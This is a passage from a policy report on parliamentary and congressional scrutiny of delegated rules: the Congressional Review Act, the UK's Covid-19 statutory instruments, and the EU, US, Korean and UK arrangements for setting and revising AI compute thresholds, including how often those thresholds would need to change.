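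Defenders of the Act reply that agencies should not be able to avoid Congress by deciding that their own actions are not rules. Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a legal group that favours limited government, told Brugger that "these things should be submitted to Congress." Kevin Cramer, a Republican senator who led the effort against the North Dakota plan, argues in *The Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the bureau ignored nearby residents and Congress's instruction to keep the land open to several uses. He cites the state governor's estimate that the plan would cost North Dakota $34 million a year in oil and gas revenue.

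The defenders have a better case on the land plans than on the waivers. GAO, which has no stake in the policy, found that the plans met the legal definition of a rule, and a plan that closes land to coal leasing affects many people. On the waivers, both of the authorities that Congress normally relies on disagreed with the senators. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate's environment committee, thought such cases would be "very, very rare", but by the votes in December 2026 the EPA had sent Congress six more.

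An AI regulator might make similar decisions about individual companies, for example by exempting one developer's model from a threshold. Under the usual reading of the CRA, Congress could not use the fast procedure against such an exemption. After 2025, the availability of that procedure depends on whether a majority of senators is willing to call the exemption a rule.

### Resetting a number after Congress cancels it

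The ban on a "substantially the same" rule has no time limit, whereas the equivalent ban in Australia lasts six months. Congress can lift the American ban by passing a new Act, but opponents in the Senate can filibuster it like any ordinary bill. Once a simple majority has cancelled a compute threshold, 60 senators may therefore have to agree before the agency can set a similar one.

The CRA does not define "substantially the same". Suppose an agency lowers a threshold from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP shortly before an election, and a new Congress and president cancel the change, returning the threshold to 10²⁶. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ two years later. By then even officials who opposed the original change might want a lower threshold.

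A court could read the ban in several ways:

- **It bars only a repeat of the same rule.** The agency could set 2.5 × 10²⁵, and perhaps also 5 × 10²⁵ if it had new evidence.
- **It bars a rule with the same practical effect.** The court would have to compare the companies each figure binds. A very different number could then be too similar, if it caught the same companies as the cancelled one would have done two years earlier. The original number might be acceptable, if many more companies had passed it.
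- **It bars the same approach.** The agency could not lower the threshold at all, and the figure would stay at 10²⁶. After four years it would be 16 times too high to catch the ability it was meant to catch.

The last reading would do the most damage if the cancelled rule was the agency's first, because there would be no earlier threshold to return to and developers would face none until Congress passed a new Act.

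The courts have not settled the question. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states, recently read the ban narrowly, and Jones and Revesz's organisation has urged an appeals court in Washington to do the same. If other courts agree, agencies will keep most of their freedom to reset a number. Until then, they must weigh the risk of a lawsuit over each new figure. Ten years after Congress cancelled the Labor Department's rule on workplace injuries, the legal writers Adam Finkel and Jason Sullivan still asked whether the department could ever regulate the subject again.

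Congress has already cancelled rules that set numerical limits. In May 2025 it cancelled a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that would have let the bureau supervise payment apps handling at least 50 million transactions a year, except those run by small businesses. Of the rules on GAO's list, this is the closest parallel to a compute threshold, because the number determined which companies the agency could supervise. If the bureau issued a new rule with a threshold of 100 million, it would cover fewer companies, but it would be unclear whether the rule was different enough to be allowed. On the same day, Congress cancelled efficiency standards for walk-in coolers, commercial refrigerators and some gas water heaters. The Energy Department faces the same uncertainty if better technology makes stricter standards worthwhile.

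Congress could reduce the problem in the Act that gives an agency the power to set a compute threshold. That Act could state that the ban does not stop the agency from choosing a different figure, or say how far a new figure must differ from the cancelled one.

### Making Congress approve major rules

Some critics of agencies support a proposal known as the REINS Act, under which a major rule could not take effect until both chambers had approved it. The House has passed a bill of this kind, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, but major rules still take effect without a vote. Supporters such as the Pacific Legal Foundation argue, in *The Congressional Review Act*, that it would make legislators take responsibility for rules that have the force of law. The workload would be heavy, since agencies issued 462 major rules in the Biden years, or about 115 a year. Opponents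 could also defeat a rule simply by delaying the vote. An AI agency's larger changes to a threshold might need approval from both chambers while its smaller ones did not, which would give the agency a reason to lower the figure in small steps. If Congress did not vote on a change, the old figure would stay in force, however much the technology had changed.

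## Rules that changed every week: the Covid-19 regulations

During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers rewrote rules faster than an AI regulator will probably need to. This period provides the best evidence of how scrutiny works when a rule may change or lapse before legislators can debate it.

The UK government laid 582 instruments dealing with the virus between January 2020 and early March 2022, according to the Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard, 2020-2022* (2020). They made up 30% of all instruments laid in that time, and from March 2020 the government laid an average of six of them a week. Ministers made them using powers in 140 Acts. Only 27 relied on the Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament had passed in three sitting days to deal with the emergency. For the lockdowns in England, ministers used the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, to which Parliament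 had added emergency powers in 2008.

| Procedure | Instruments | Share | When Parliament could vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 417 | 72% | After it became law |
| Made affirmative | 118 | 20% | After it became law |
| Draft affirmative | 44 | 8% | Before it became law |
| Other | 3 | Under 1% | Two had no vote and one had a longer approval process |

Ministers had signed 537 of the Covid-19 instruments (92%) into law before Parliament received them. Of the 417 negative instruments, 228 came into force with less than the conventional 21 days' notice. Sixty-six instruments took effect before ministers had laid them.

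The share of coronavirus instruments made under the negative procedure was normal, but ministers handled those that needed approval in an unusual way. In a September 2020 briefing, the director of the Hansard Society reported that ministers had used the made affirmative procedure for 60 coronavirus instruments, compared with 58 on all subjects in the previous two parliamentary sessions (Fox, 2020). They had used the draft affirmative procedure, which normally covers about a quarter of instruments, for only eight of 247.

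Ministers made 100 of the 118 made affirmative instruments under an urgent power in the 1984 Act. To use it, a minister only had to declare that they thought the rule was too urgent to wait for approval. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) found that using the power was not always justified. On 11 May 2020 the government advised people to wear face coverings, but it did not make them compulsory on public transport until 15 June or in shops until 24 July, and it used the urgent power each time. When MPs asked a health minister that September why the rule for shops had been urgent, the minister replied, "I will look further into what the urgency was". Ministers argued that the evidence on face coverings was still developing in May, and that they needed the rules once more people were travelling and shopping.

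### Debating a rule that had already gone

By late September 2020, MPs had debated 32 of the made affirmative instruments. Fox calculated that the debates took place an average of 31 days after the rules took effect, with a range of 8 to 61 days. Ministers had revoked another eight before MPs could debate them. Parliament usually had 28 days to approve an instrument, but the count stopped during long recesses, so rules made in the summer could stay in force for many weeks without a vote.

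Seeking Parliament's approval before a rule took effect did not take much longer than seeking it afterwards. In the same period, MPs and peers debated seven draft affirmative instruments, on average 33 days after ministers laid them. The sample is small, but it suggests that the main difference between the procedures was whether people had to obey the old rule or the new one until Parliament debated the change.

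Parliament could end up debating rules that ministers had already replaced, as happened with the limits on meeting people outdoors. On 13 May 2020, a second set of amendments to England's first lockdown rules let people meet one person from another household outdoors. On 1 June, a third set allowed groups of up to six. A Commons committee debated the second set on 10 June, nine days after the third had replaced it. The debate lasted 38 minutes, according to *Delegated legislation in the pandemic* (Lock, de Londras and Grez Hidalgo, 2023). Justin Madders, a Labour MP on the committee, called the process "a rubber-stamping exercise". The Lords debated the second set for 85 minutes on 15 June, and Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, described the debate as "academic".

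If either House had voted against the amendments, it would have been unclear what the law was, because each set changed parts of the original lockdown regulations and the next set changed some of those parts again. Tom Hickman, a barrister and law professor whom the House of Lords Constitution Committee quoted, argued that Parliament was never going to reject regulations when it could not foresee the consequences. The same uncertainty would arise if MPs rejected an AI agency's April threshold after its July threshold had replaced it.

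The deadline for approval took effect once, when a set of self-isolation rules from late 2021 lapsed. Nobody had scheduled a vote on them because of a clerical oversight. Ministers replaced them in January 2022.

The nearest pandemic equivalent of an AI threshold was the list of countries from which travellers could enter England without quarantine. Ministers used the negative procedure to change the entries more than 50 times, leaving the legal framework much the same, before they replaced the whole set of regulations in May 2021. By late September 2020 they had made 16 instruments in the series, and MPs had debated none of them. MPs had prayed against only eight of the 178 negative coronavirus instruments laid by then, and had debated one of those prayers.

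Changing a list this quickly also led to mistakes. In late October 2021 ministers left 12 countries off a list of those whose vaccination certificates England recognised, and had to lay a correction three days later. When the Omicron variant appeared that November, they amended the travel rules five times in 11 days.

### A study of the first year

Lock and colleagues, who are legal scholars, made the most detailed study of how Parliament handled these rules. They searched Hansard for debates on "coronavirus regulations" between 9 March 2020 and 9 March 2021 and got 123 results. After removing duplicates and items that members had approved without discussion, they read about 54 hours of debate on the remaining 81 sets of regulations. Ministers made 415 coronavirus regulations that year, about a third of all statutory instruments. Of these, 330 followed the negative procedure and got no debate.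 The paper's figures of 81 and 330 add up to 411, not 415, but the difference is too small to affect the findings.

The researchers judged the regulations against what they call a constitutional bargain, which they drew from parliamentary reports going back to 1932. Under this bargain, Parliament may delegate its power to make law if the parent Act clearly limits that power, ministers use it with restraint, and Parliament can meaningfully scrutinise the resulting rules. To assess scrutiny, they used the legal scholar Adam Tucker's test, which requires a minister to justify the rule in public and Parliament to have a real chance of defeating it.

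They concluded that all three parts of the bargain had failed. On limits, they pointed out that ministers had made 65 of the 81 regulations under the emergency part of the 1984 Act. To use that part, a minister needs to do little more than respond to a serious and imminent threat and consider the restriction proportionate. The Court of Appeal said the words of the main power "could not be broader".

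On restraint, they counted eight regulations that made a major change to the government's approach or reversed it. They also found that ministers had used the pandemic to justify unrelated policies. One set of regulations with "Coronavirus" in its title expanded trials of electric scooters, and another relaxed planning law, with some of the changes permanent. Ministers made both under the negative procedure.

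They found that ministers had used the made affirmative procedure for 67 of the 81 regulations (83%) and had published an impact assessment for only one. Members debated ten sets of regulations after the regulations had expired or ministers had replaced or amended them enough to make the debate pointless. Twenty-nine debates, about a third of the total, took place 25 days or more after the regulations came into force.

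The sample probably makes scrutiny look better than it was, because it includes only the regulations that Parliament debated. The evidence is weaker for the researchers' claim that ministers in effect made a practice of scheduling debates just before the deadline, by which time new regulations were ready. Ministers may sometimes have done this, but recesses and backlogs also caused delay. In one week of September 2020, MPs debated 17 instruments left over from the summer. The government could still have moved faster. Fox found that on ten of the first 15 main sitting days that month, no Commons committee met to consider a coronavirus instrument.

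The study does not include an ordinary year for comparison, so it cannot show how much difference the pandemic made. The researchers say the pandemic exposed weaknesses that were already there.

### A committee that kept up

The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, which examines the policy of instruments, did work at this speed. Its *Response to Call for Evidence on UK Public Health Emergency Powers* describes how it read every coronavirus instrument with a parliamentary procedure, 534 by its own count. Members considered made affirmative instruments at the first possible meeting, and the government usually timed Lords debates to follow the committee's reports. The committee also published a short description of each instrument every week.

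The committee had more trouble getting useful explanations. The health department's memoranda grew into long histories of earlier rules, most of them obsolete, and ended with a sentence or two about the new one. One said the instrument would apply "easements" already made elsewhere in England, but did not explain what they were or why they were safe. The department rewrote a particularly poor memorandum at the committee's request.

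Departments also avoided estimating the effects of their rules. They repeatedly used a stock sentence saying that an impact assessment would be disproportionate because the instrument would last less than 12 months. The chairman of the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks these assessments, told peers that officials had missed an opportunity to measure the effects of closing gyms or restaurants in the first lockdown and use the results to plan the second and third.

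Even when Parliament voted on regulations in advance, it did not always have good information. In July 2021 ministers asked both Houses to approve draft regulations that would require care home workers to be vaccinated against Covid. The department published a brief list of likely effects the day before the debate, but did not publish a full assessment until November. It then extended the requirement to health service staff, and the Regulatory Policy Committee rated several sections of the assessment for that extension unfit for purpose. Ministers revoked the requirement in March 2022, just before compulsory dismissals were due to begin.

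The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee also identified why the rules needed so many amendments. In the summer of 2020, ministers wrote separate regulations for individual towns, in such detail that reopening gyms in one place or closing dance studios in another required a new instrument. The pace also caused errors, and correcting each one took another instrument. That October, ministers introduced three national tiers of restrictions, after which a single instrument could move many towns from one tier to another. The committee recommended this method for future emergencies.

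Lock and colleagues instead cite the tiers as a leading example of ministers making major policy without an Act. The two views are compatible, because the tiers made each later change easier to follow but the important decisions were now what each tier required and when a town should move between tiers. Ministers made those decisions in regulations that Parliament could not amend.

### Promises and proposals

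MPs won one concession. On 30 September 2020, facing a threatened rebellion by government backbenchers, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised that Parliament would vote on significant national measures before they took effect "wherever possible". Practice improved a little. In the 2021–22 session, 26% of instruments with "coronavirus" in their titles came fully into force within 48 hours of being laid before Parliament, down from 35% in the session before. Another 15% took effect before they were laid, although ministers had lifted most restrictions by then.

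The House of Lords Constitution Committee wanted emergency regulations to expire after three months unless both Houses renewed them. It wanted a debate within 21 days where a vote in advance was impossible. It also noted that Parliament had already passed a stricter emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Regulations under that Act lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, last at most 30 days, and can be amended by Parliament. Ministers said they could not use the Act because it was meant for sudden events and the pandemic had given some warning.

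The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Core decision-making and political governance*, published in November 2025, recommended the draft affirmative procedure as the standard for wide-ranging emergency powers under public health law. It also recommended that rules made without prior approval should typically expire within two months. The UK government replied in March 2026 that expiry dates could be useful, but that the governments of the day should choose the procedure for each emergency.

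### Australia and New Zealand

Under Australia's Biosecurity Act 2015, the health minister can impose emergency requirements that override other laws. These are exempt from disallowance, so neither House of Parliament can cancel them. From March 2020 until late 2021, the minister used this power to stop Australians leaving the country without permission. Lock and colleagues say that a sizeable proportion of Australia's pandemic instruments were exempt from parliamentary scrutiny, and that the long suspension of Parliament made this worse. The time limit for disallowing the other instruments also stopped running during the suspension.

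In New Zealand, most pandemic rules were orders under the COVID-19 Public Health Response Act 2020. Each order took effect without a vote but lapsed unless the House of Representatives approved it within a fixed period. The Regulations Review Committee complained early on that some orders were unclear. In August 2020 it reported that departments had been "receptive" and that the quality of the rules had "significantly improved". The committee was judging its own influence after only a few months, and the improvement concerned the rules' clarity, not whether the restrictions were right.

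Lock and colleagues attribute New Zealand's better result to its government's willingness to engage with Parliament. A deadline for approval cannot explain it, because the British made affirmative procedure had one too. If Lock and colleagues are right, copying New Zealand's procedure into an AI law would not by itself bring the same result.

### What carries over to an AI threshold

An AI threshold that changed every three months would usually avoid the worst of these problems. If MPs debated a new threshold 31 days after it took effect, the average during the pandemic, it would still have about two months to run. After the longest wait, 61 days, it would have one month left. But if an agency changed it every month, a debate after the average wait would be about a threshold that no longer applied.

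Urgency would also be harder to claim for AI thresholds. Infections could double within days, whereas developers usually take months to find cheaper ways to train models, so an agency could begin the approval process well before it needed a lower threshold. A sudden discovery that existing models had a dangerous ability would be a better reason to act before approval. The history of the face covering rules suggests that, if the Act lets the minister decide what is urgent, officials may also use the fast route when they are simply late.

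Ministers can use urgent powers to help companies as well as restrict them. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee questioned why ministers had rushed through quarantine exemptions for poultry slaughterers and for engineers on a high-speed railway, and suspected that the reasons were commercial. A minister could similarly use a power intended for new dangers to raise an AI threshold just before a particular developer released a model.

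If each AI threshold expired after three months, a department could each time give the usual excuse for having no impact assessment, that the rule was too short-lived to assess. Over two years it might set eight thresholds and greatly increase the number of companies with legal duties, without ever estimating the cost or the benefit.

The committee complained about rules that ministers could turn on and off. Some pandemic regulations let a minister do this by publishing a decision on the government's website, and the committee asked departments to explain how Parliament would find out. An AI threshold published on an agency's web page would raise the same problem.

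David Halpern, who led a government-linked team of behavioural researchers, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that many people did not understand the rules or know which tier they were in. Such confusion matters less for AI. Millions of people had to follow the Covid-19 rules in their daily lives, but a compute threshold would bind a much smaller number of companies, most of which could pay lawyers to follow the changes.

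But MPs also had a reason to care about the pandemic rules, which closed their constituents' businesses and kept families apart, and newspapers reported each change. Even so, most of the instruments got no debate in the first year, including the early changes to the travel list. An AI threshold would attract far less attention.

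## AI thresholds and definitions in law, and who may change them

By December 2026 several governments had put AI thresholds or definitions into law. They had made very different choices about who could change them.

| Law | Main test for extra duties | Who can change it | What the legislature can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission | Object before the change takes effect |
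| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties for firms whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | The state legislature | Pass a new Act |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | The state legislature | Pass a new Act |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus other conditions | The government, by decree | Criticise the decree but not cancel it |
| UK Online Safety Act, as amended in 2026 | No number yet; ministers can define the AI services covered | A minister, by regulations | Approve or reject a draft |

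### The European Commission's number

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The model then counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The same article requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the threshold by delegated act as technology develops. A delegated act is the EU's nearest equivalent to an instrument.

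The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. It then sends the act to the elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Either can object within three months or extend that period by another three, but neither can change the figure. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, which is 361 of 720, so absent members in effect count against an objection.

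This works much like the British negative procedure, except that the time for objecting normally runs out before the rule takes effect. AI developers would not have to comply with a figure that legislators could still cancel, but it would usually be at least three months before a new figure took effect.

The Parliament seldom objects to the Commission's delegated acts. The Commission adopts more than a hundred in a typical year, and the Parliament has objected at least six times since 2014, well under 1% of the total. In 2014 it rejected a definition of engineered nanomaterials for food labels, partly because it left out additives already on the market. In 2016 it rejected rules on baby food and rules on what firms must tell people who buy investment products. The Commission rewrote the investment rules, and they took effect a year later than planned.

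The other three objections concerned a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. In 2024 the Parliament blocked the removal of the United Arab Emirates and Gibraltar from that list, but the Commission removed both in 2025 and the Parliament let the change through. The best-known attempt to object failed in July 2022, when 278 members voted against classing some gas and nuclear power as sustainable investments, short of the 353 needed. Members sometimes contest technical lists and definitions when they see a political question in them. They might well contest a compute threshold that decided which European companies had legal duties.

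By spring 2026 the Commission had not sent the Parliament any AI threshold to contest. France and Germany had pushed to raise the existing threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. An internal Commission note listed the review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the threshold dated from 2023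 and expected tens of models to exceed it within months. The rules on these models became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

The Parliament can block an update by objecting to it, but this does not help when a number is out of date because nobody has changed it. The Parliament cannot write an update itself. It can take the power to make updates away from the Commission, but that would also leave the old number in place.

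The Commission can also bind the developer of a model below 10²⁵ FLOP by designating the model as posing systemic risk, if its abilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This is a decision about one model and not a delegated act, so the Parliament and the Council have no right to object. Designation makes a threshold that is too high less dangerous, because the Commission can pick up missed models one at a time. But legislators who watched only the threshold would miss some of the decisions about who is regulated.

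The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One amendment, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds to the Commission's workload by requiring more delegated acts by 2 August 2027. These fall under a provision that limits duties on high-risk systems where other EU law already gives equal protection.

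### Numbers in American statutes and a Korean decree

President Joe Biden set the first American compute threshold in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they had trained the model mainly on biological sequence data. Both figures were placeholders, as the order told the Commerce Department to write its own technical conditions and update them regularly, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. Congress did not vote on the figures, and Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

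California's legislators tried to keep the computing threshold in a bill called SB 1047 from going out of date. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. As developers learned to do more with less computation, the second test would have covered more models without anyone amending the law.

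After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced the second test with a cost condition. A model now had to use more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute figure, and the original figure would have continued if the agency did nothing. Only a new Act could have changed the $100 million. As computing became cheaper, more models would have fallen below that amount and outside the definition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

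Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It has the same figure of 10²⁶, and it counts computation that the developer later uses to fine-tune the model. Only the legislature can change the figure or the law's definitions, by passing a bill, but from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also puts 10²⁶ in the statute. These states have kept the strongest check, because legislators can debate and amend any new figure, but a change may take most of a legislative session or may not happen.

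Congress has passed no equivalent. The three main proposals from its members are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If that regulator set a threshold by rule, the rule would go to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, unless the new law provided otherwise. A decision to block one company's model would normally not be subject to that review.

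South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, attaches safety duties to models above a computation threshold that the government sets by presidential decree. The decree puts the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adds other conditions. Ministries must send new decrees to a committee of the National Assembly, which can object that a decree departs from its parent Act, but the Assembly cannot cancel the decree. The Australian Senate committee is in a similar position when it reviews an exempt instrument.

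### What British ministers asked for in 2026

The UK has no compute threshold, but in 2026 its ministers took wide powers over AI services by amending the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes internet companies deal with illegal content. The 2023 Act covered chatbots that searched the live internet or let users share content with each other, but not those that drew their answers only from their own model. Ofcom, the communications regulator, admitted that this limited what it could do when people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children without consent.

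The government responded in March 2026 with a new clause in the Crime and Policing Bill, which had already reached report stage in the Lords. The clause, now section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lets the Secretary of State amend any provision of the Online Safety Act, except the section defining "harm", to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content or from criminals' use of AI services for the most serious listed offences.

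An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small share of its content. Ministers can use regulations to change definitions in the 2023 Act, decide what counts as "AI-generated" and exempt kinds of service. The regulations can also give the Secretary of State power to set "threshold conditions", similar to the existing conditions on user numbers and features that sort social media companies into categories.

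Both Houses must approve a draft of the first regulations, but section 248 does not specify a procedure for later regulations that set or change the threshold conditions. Members who want a say over those numbers would have to look for it in the first draft, which they can accept or reject but not amend.

In the March *Delegated powers memorandum*, ministers said they wanted the power so that they could act quickly after a consultation instead of waiting for another suitable bill. They said they could not write detailed duties into the Act before they had the evidence, and that the duties needed tailoring because chatbots work differently from search engines and social media. Ministers also argued that the power was predictable, because the new duties would resemble existing ones.

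Critics worried mostly about who would use the power next. The legal scholar Lorna Woods, who advises a network of online safety campaigners, told Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, that the changes could add about a third to the Act. Owen Bennett, formerly of Ofcom, feared that the public would lose trust in a law that the minister of the day could rewrite. Others expected companies to find the rules easier to challenge in court, or to lobby a few ministers instead of many MPs. In the Lords debate in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked for an assurance that ministers would not use the power to change how the law treats services unrelated to AI. The enacted text ties every amendment to AI-related harm, but does not expressly rule out such changes.

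Both Houses will have to debate and approve the regulations, although the Commons debate will probably be short. Some press accounts understated Parliament's role. Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms* reported that ministers could change the rules without full parliamentary approval, and Yan's article suggested that Parliament could not discuss the rules' merits. Elena Abrusci, a law lecturer, called the remaining supervision "extremely limited", but accepted that the approach was not new, since ministers could already add offences to the Act by regulations.

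Woods also pointed out that the bill's subject had limited the power. Because the bill was about crime, the clause had to concern illegal activity, whereas many worries about chatbots concern addiction and mental health. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist, saw this limit as a safeguard because it tied the amendments to specific harms.

The second power, in the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, lets ministers make regulations ordering providers to block or restrict children's access to any internet service or feature that the ministers specify. Both Houses must approve the regulations. Peers had wanted the Act itself to require age checks and effectively ban under-16s from certain services, while the government preferred to decide by regulations. The final Act was a compromise with more safeguards, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). MPs spent little time on the principle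 of such a broad power. According to *Last-Minute Powers*, by the campaign site Rights for Children, just one MP, the Liberal Democrat Munira Wilson, raised the danger of open-ended Henry VIII powers.

Parliament added deadlines to both powers, which is unusual and addresses a problem the EU has had. Ministers had three months to report on progress towards the children's regulations and a further 12 months to lay a draft. If they miss that date, they must explain why and lay one within six months. In its *Fact sheet* (2026), the culture department (DCMS) promised the first regulations before the end of 2026, to take effect in spring 2027. For the AI power, ministers must lay either a draft or a progress report by 31 December 2026.

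The children's Act also lets ministers change the age at which a child may consent to an online service's use of their data, but only to between 13 and 16. Parliament could limit a compute threshold in the same way, for example by letting a minister choose any figure from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, though a range that wide would leave most of the decision to the minister.

A less noticed change lets regulations refer to an outside document "as amended from time to time". Ministers want to use it to identify the services most popular with children, based on a research organisation's findings. Ofcom will order those services to preserve a child's data after the child dies. The memorandum argued that it "would not be feasible" to amend the regulations whenever children's habits changed, even though these regulations need only the negative procedure.

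In April ministers asked for more powers over the Online Safety Act, covering intimate images shared without consent and the age and consent of people who appear in pornography. The April *Delegated powers memorandum* said that a review of the pornography rules was unfinished. The government therefore took two alternative powers, one to amend the Act and one to build a separate system, and would choose between them later.

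Ministers may also want to suspend rules. In October 2025 the technology department proposed an "AI Growth Lab", a supervised scheme, or sandbox, in which firms could test AI products while the government relaxed some of the usual regulations. Such a power would change who has to obey a rule without changing the definition.

### Why a number goes out of date

Improvements in training methods have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, another paper from the Institute for Law & AI. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP of training to reach would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later.

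Developers have also been spending more. The computation used to train the most notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024, according to the same paper. Within a few years, ordinary training runs reach a threshold that only the largest reached when lawmakers chose it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶.

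Some of what a model can do comes from work after the main training run. Fine-tuning it on particular tasks, or teaching it to use tools, can add abilities for far less computation than the original training. A model can also do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer before it answers, but a training threshold does not count the computation this uses. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then finds that letting it reason for an hour makes it as capable as a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵, its legal classification does not change. Algorithmic progress is fairly steady, whereas a new technique of this kind can make a threshold wrong in one step.

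### How often a threshold would need to change

The answer depends first on what the threshold is for. The growth rates above show what would have to happen to a figure of 10²⁵ FLOP under two different aims.

| Aim | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep catching models with the same ability | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Keep catching only the models closest to the largest | 4–5 × 10²⁵ | 1.6–2.5 × 10²⁶ |

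After two years the figures for the two aims differ by a factor of at least 100.

How often a threshold needs updating also depends on how much error lawmakers will accept. If the computation needed for an ability halves every nine months, an agency would have to update the threshold about every three months to keep it within 25% of the right figure. If it accepted a threshold twice the right figure, it could update every nine months, and if it accepted ten times the right figure, every two and a half years.

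The rate of progress is uncertain too. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates a halving time of about eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If a threshold is allowed to be off by up to a factor of two, it would need revising every 5 to 14 months. An agency following the largest models would need to revise it every five or six months. It is therefore reasonable to plan for one to three revisions of a compute threshold a year, and four only if lawmakers insist on precision. These growth rates come from data up to 2024. If the halving time has since fallen to four or five months, the lower end of that range looks too low. Unplanned changes after a new technique would be additional.

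A definition based on capability could keep the same wording for many years, though it might need new tests every year. Executive Order 14110 described a dangerous model partly as one that substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts to make chemical or biological weapons. Someone has to decide whether a given model meets that description, and the tests they use become less useful as models learn to pass them. The Institute for Law & AI's paper on definitions suggests putting general descriptions in an Act, and specific, measurable criteria in regulations if they will need frequent updating.

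Some people think frequent revision is unnecessary, partly because a threshold is only a first filter. If crossing it leads to reporting and testing, and only the test results can lead to stricter requirements, a developer caught by mistake loses some time and money. The institute's paper on compute thresholds also treats them as a first filter, but still recommends having a way to update them. The argument is weaker for models that the filter misses, since nobody tests those.

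Another suggestion is a threshold that updates itself. Kumar and Manning considered one that catches every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028 without amendment. Its weakness is that one company's very large run would release other companies' models from regulation, even though those models had become no safer.

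Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), proposed regulating large developers, identified for example by their spending on AI research, instead of individual models. Company spending is a cruder guide to danger than a model's abilities, but the list of the biggest spenders changes slowly. SB 53 partly takes this approach with its revenue test, and California evidently thought one review a year was enough. A small firm that built a dangerous model cheaply would escape the heaviest duties while it stayed small.

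### Updates that keep the scope and updates that change it

Agencies tend to present a change to a threshold as technical maintenance, and sometimes it is. If lawmakers meant to cover models with a certain ability, and the computation needed to reach that ability has halved, then halving the threshold carries out their decision. Leaving the threshold unchanged would in effect deregulate some of those models.

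A change to a threshold can preserve the level of ability the law covers but alter the number of companies it regulates. Suppose 10 developers have models above 10²⁵ FLOP in January. By October better algorithms have halved the computation needed, and the agency lowers the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴. The law still covers the same level of ability, but that ability now costs less to develop, so 25 developers have it, and 15 companies that had no duties in January have them in October. To keep the number of regulated companies near 10, the agency would have to raise the threshold instead, which would exempt models that legislators had thought dangerous enough to regulate.

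The EU's AI Act does not settle which of these the Commission should do. The Commission is to respond to developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is usually a reason to raise it. France and Germany could ask for a higher threshold to keep up with technology, and someone worried about efficient models could give the same reason for a lower one. Either change would alter who is regulated compared with 2024, by one measure or the other.

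How developers count computation can also change which models a threshold covers. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the main stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The EU also counts computation used before release for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A model that used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁴ for these other purposes would be below a threshold of 10²⁵ if only pre-training counted, but above it under the EU's method.

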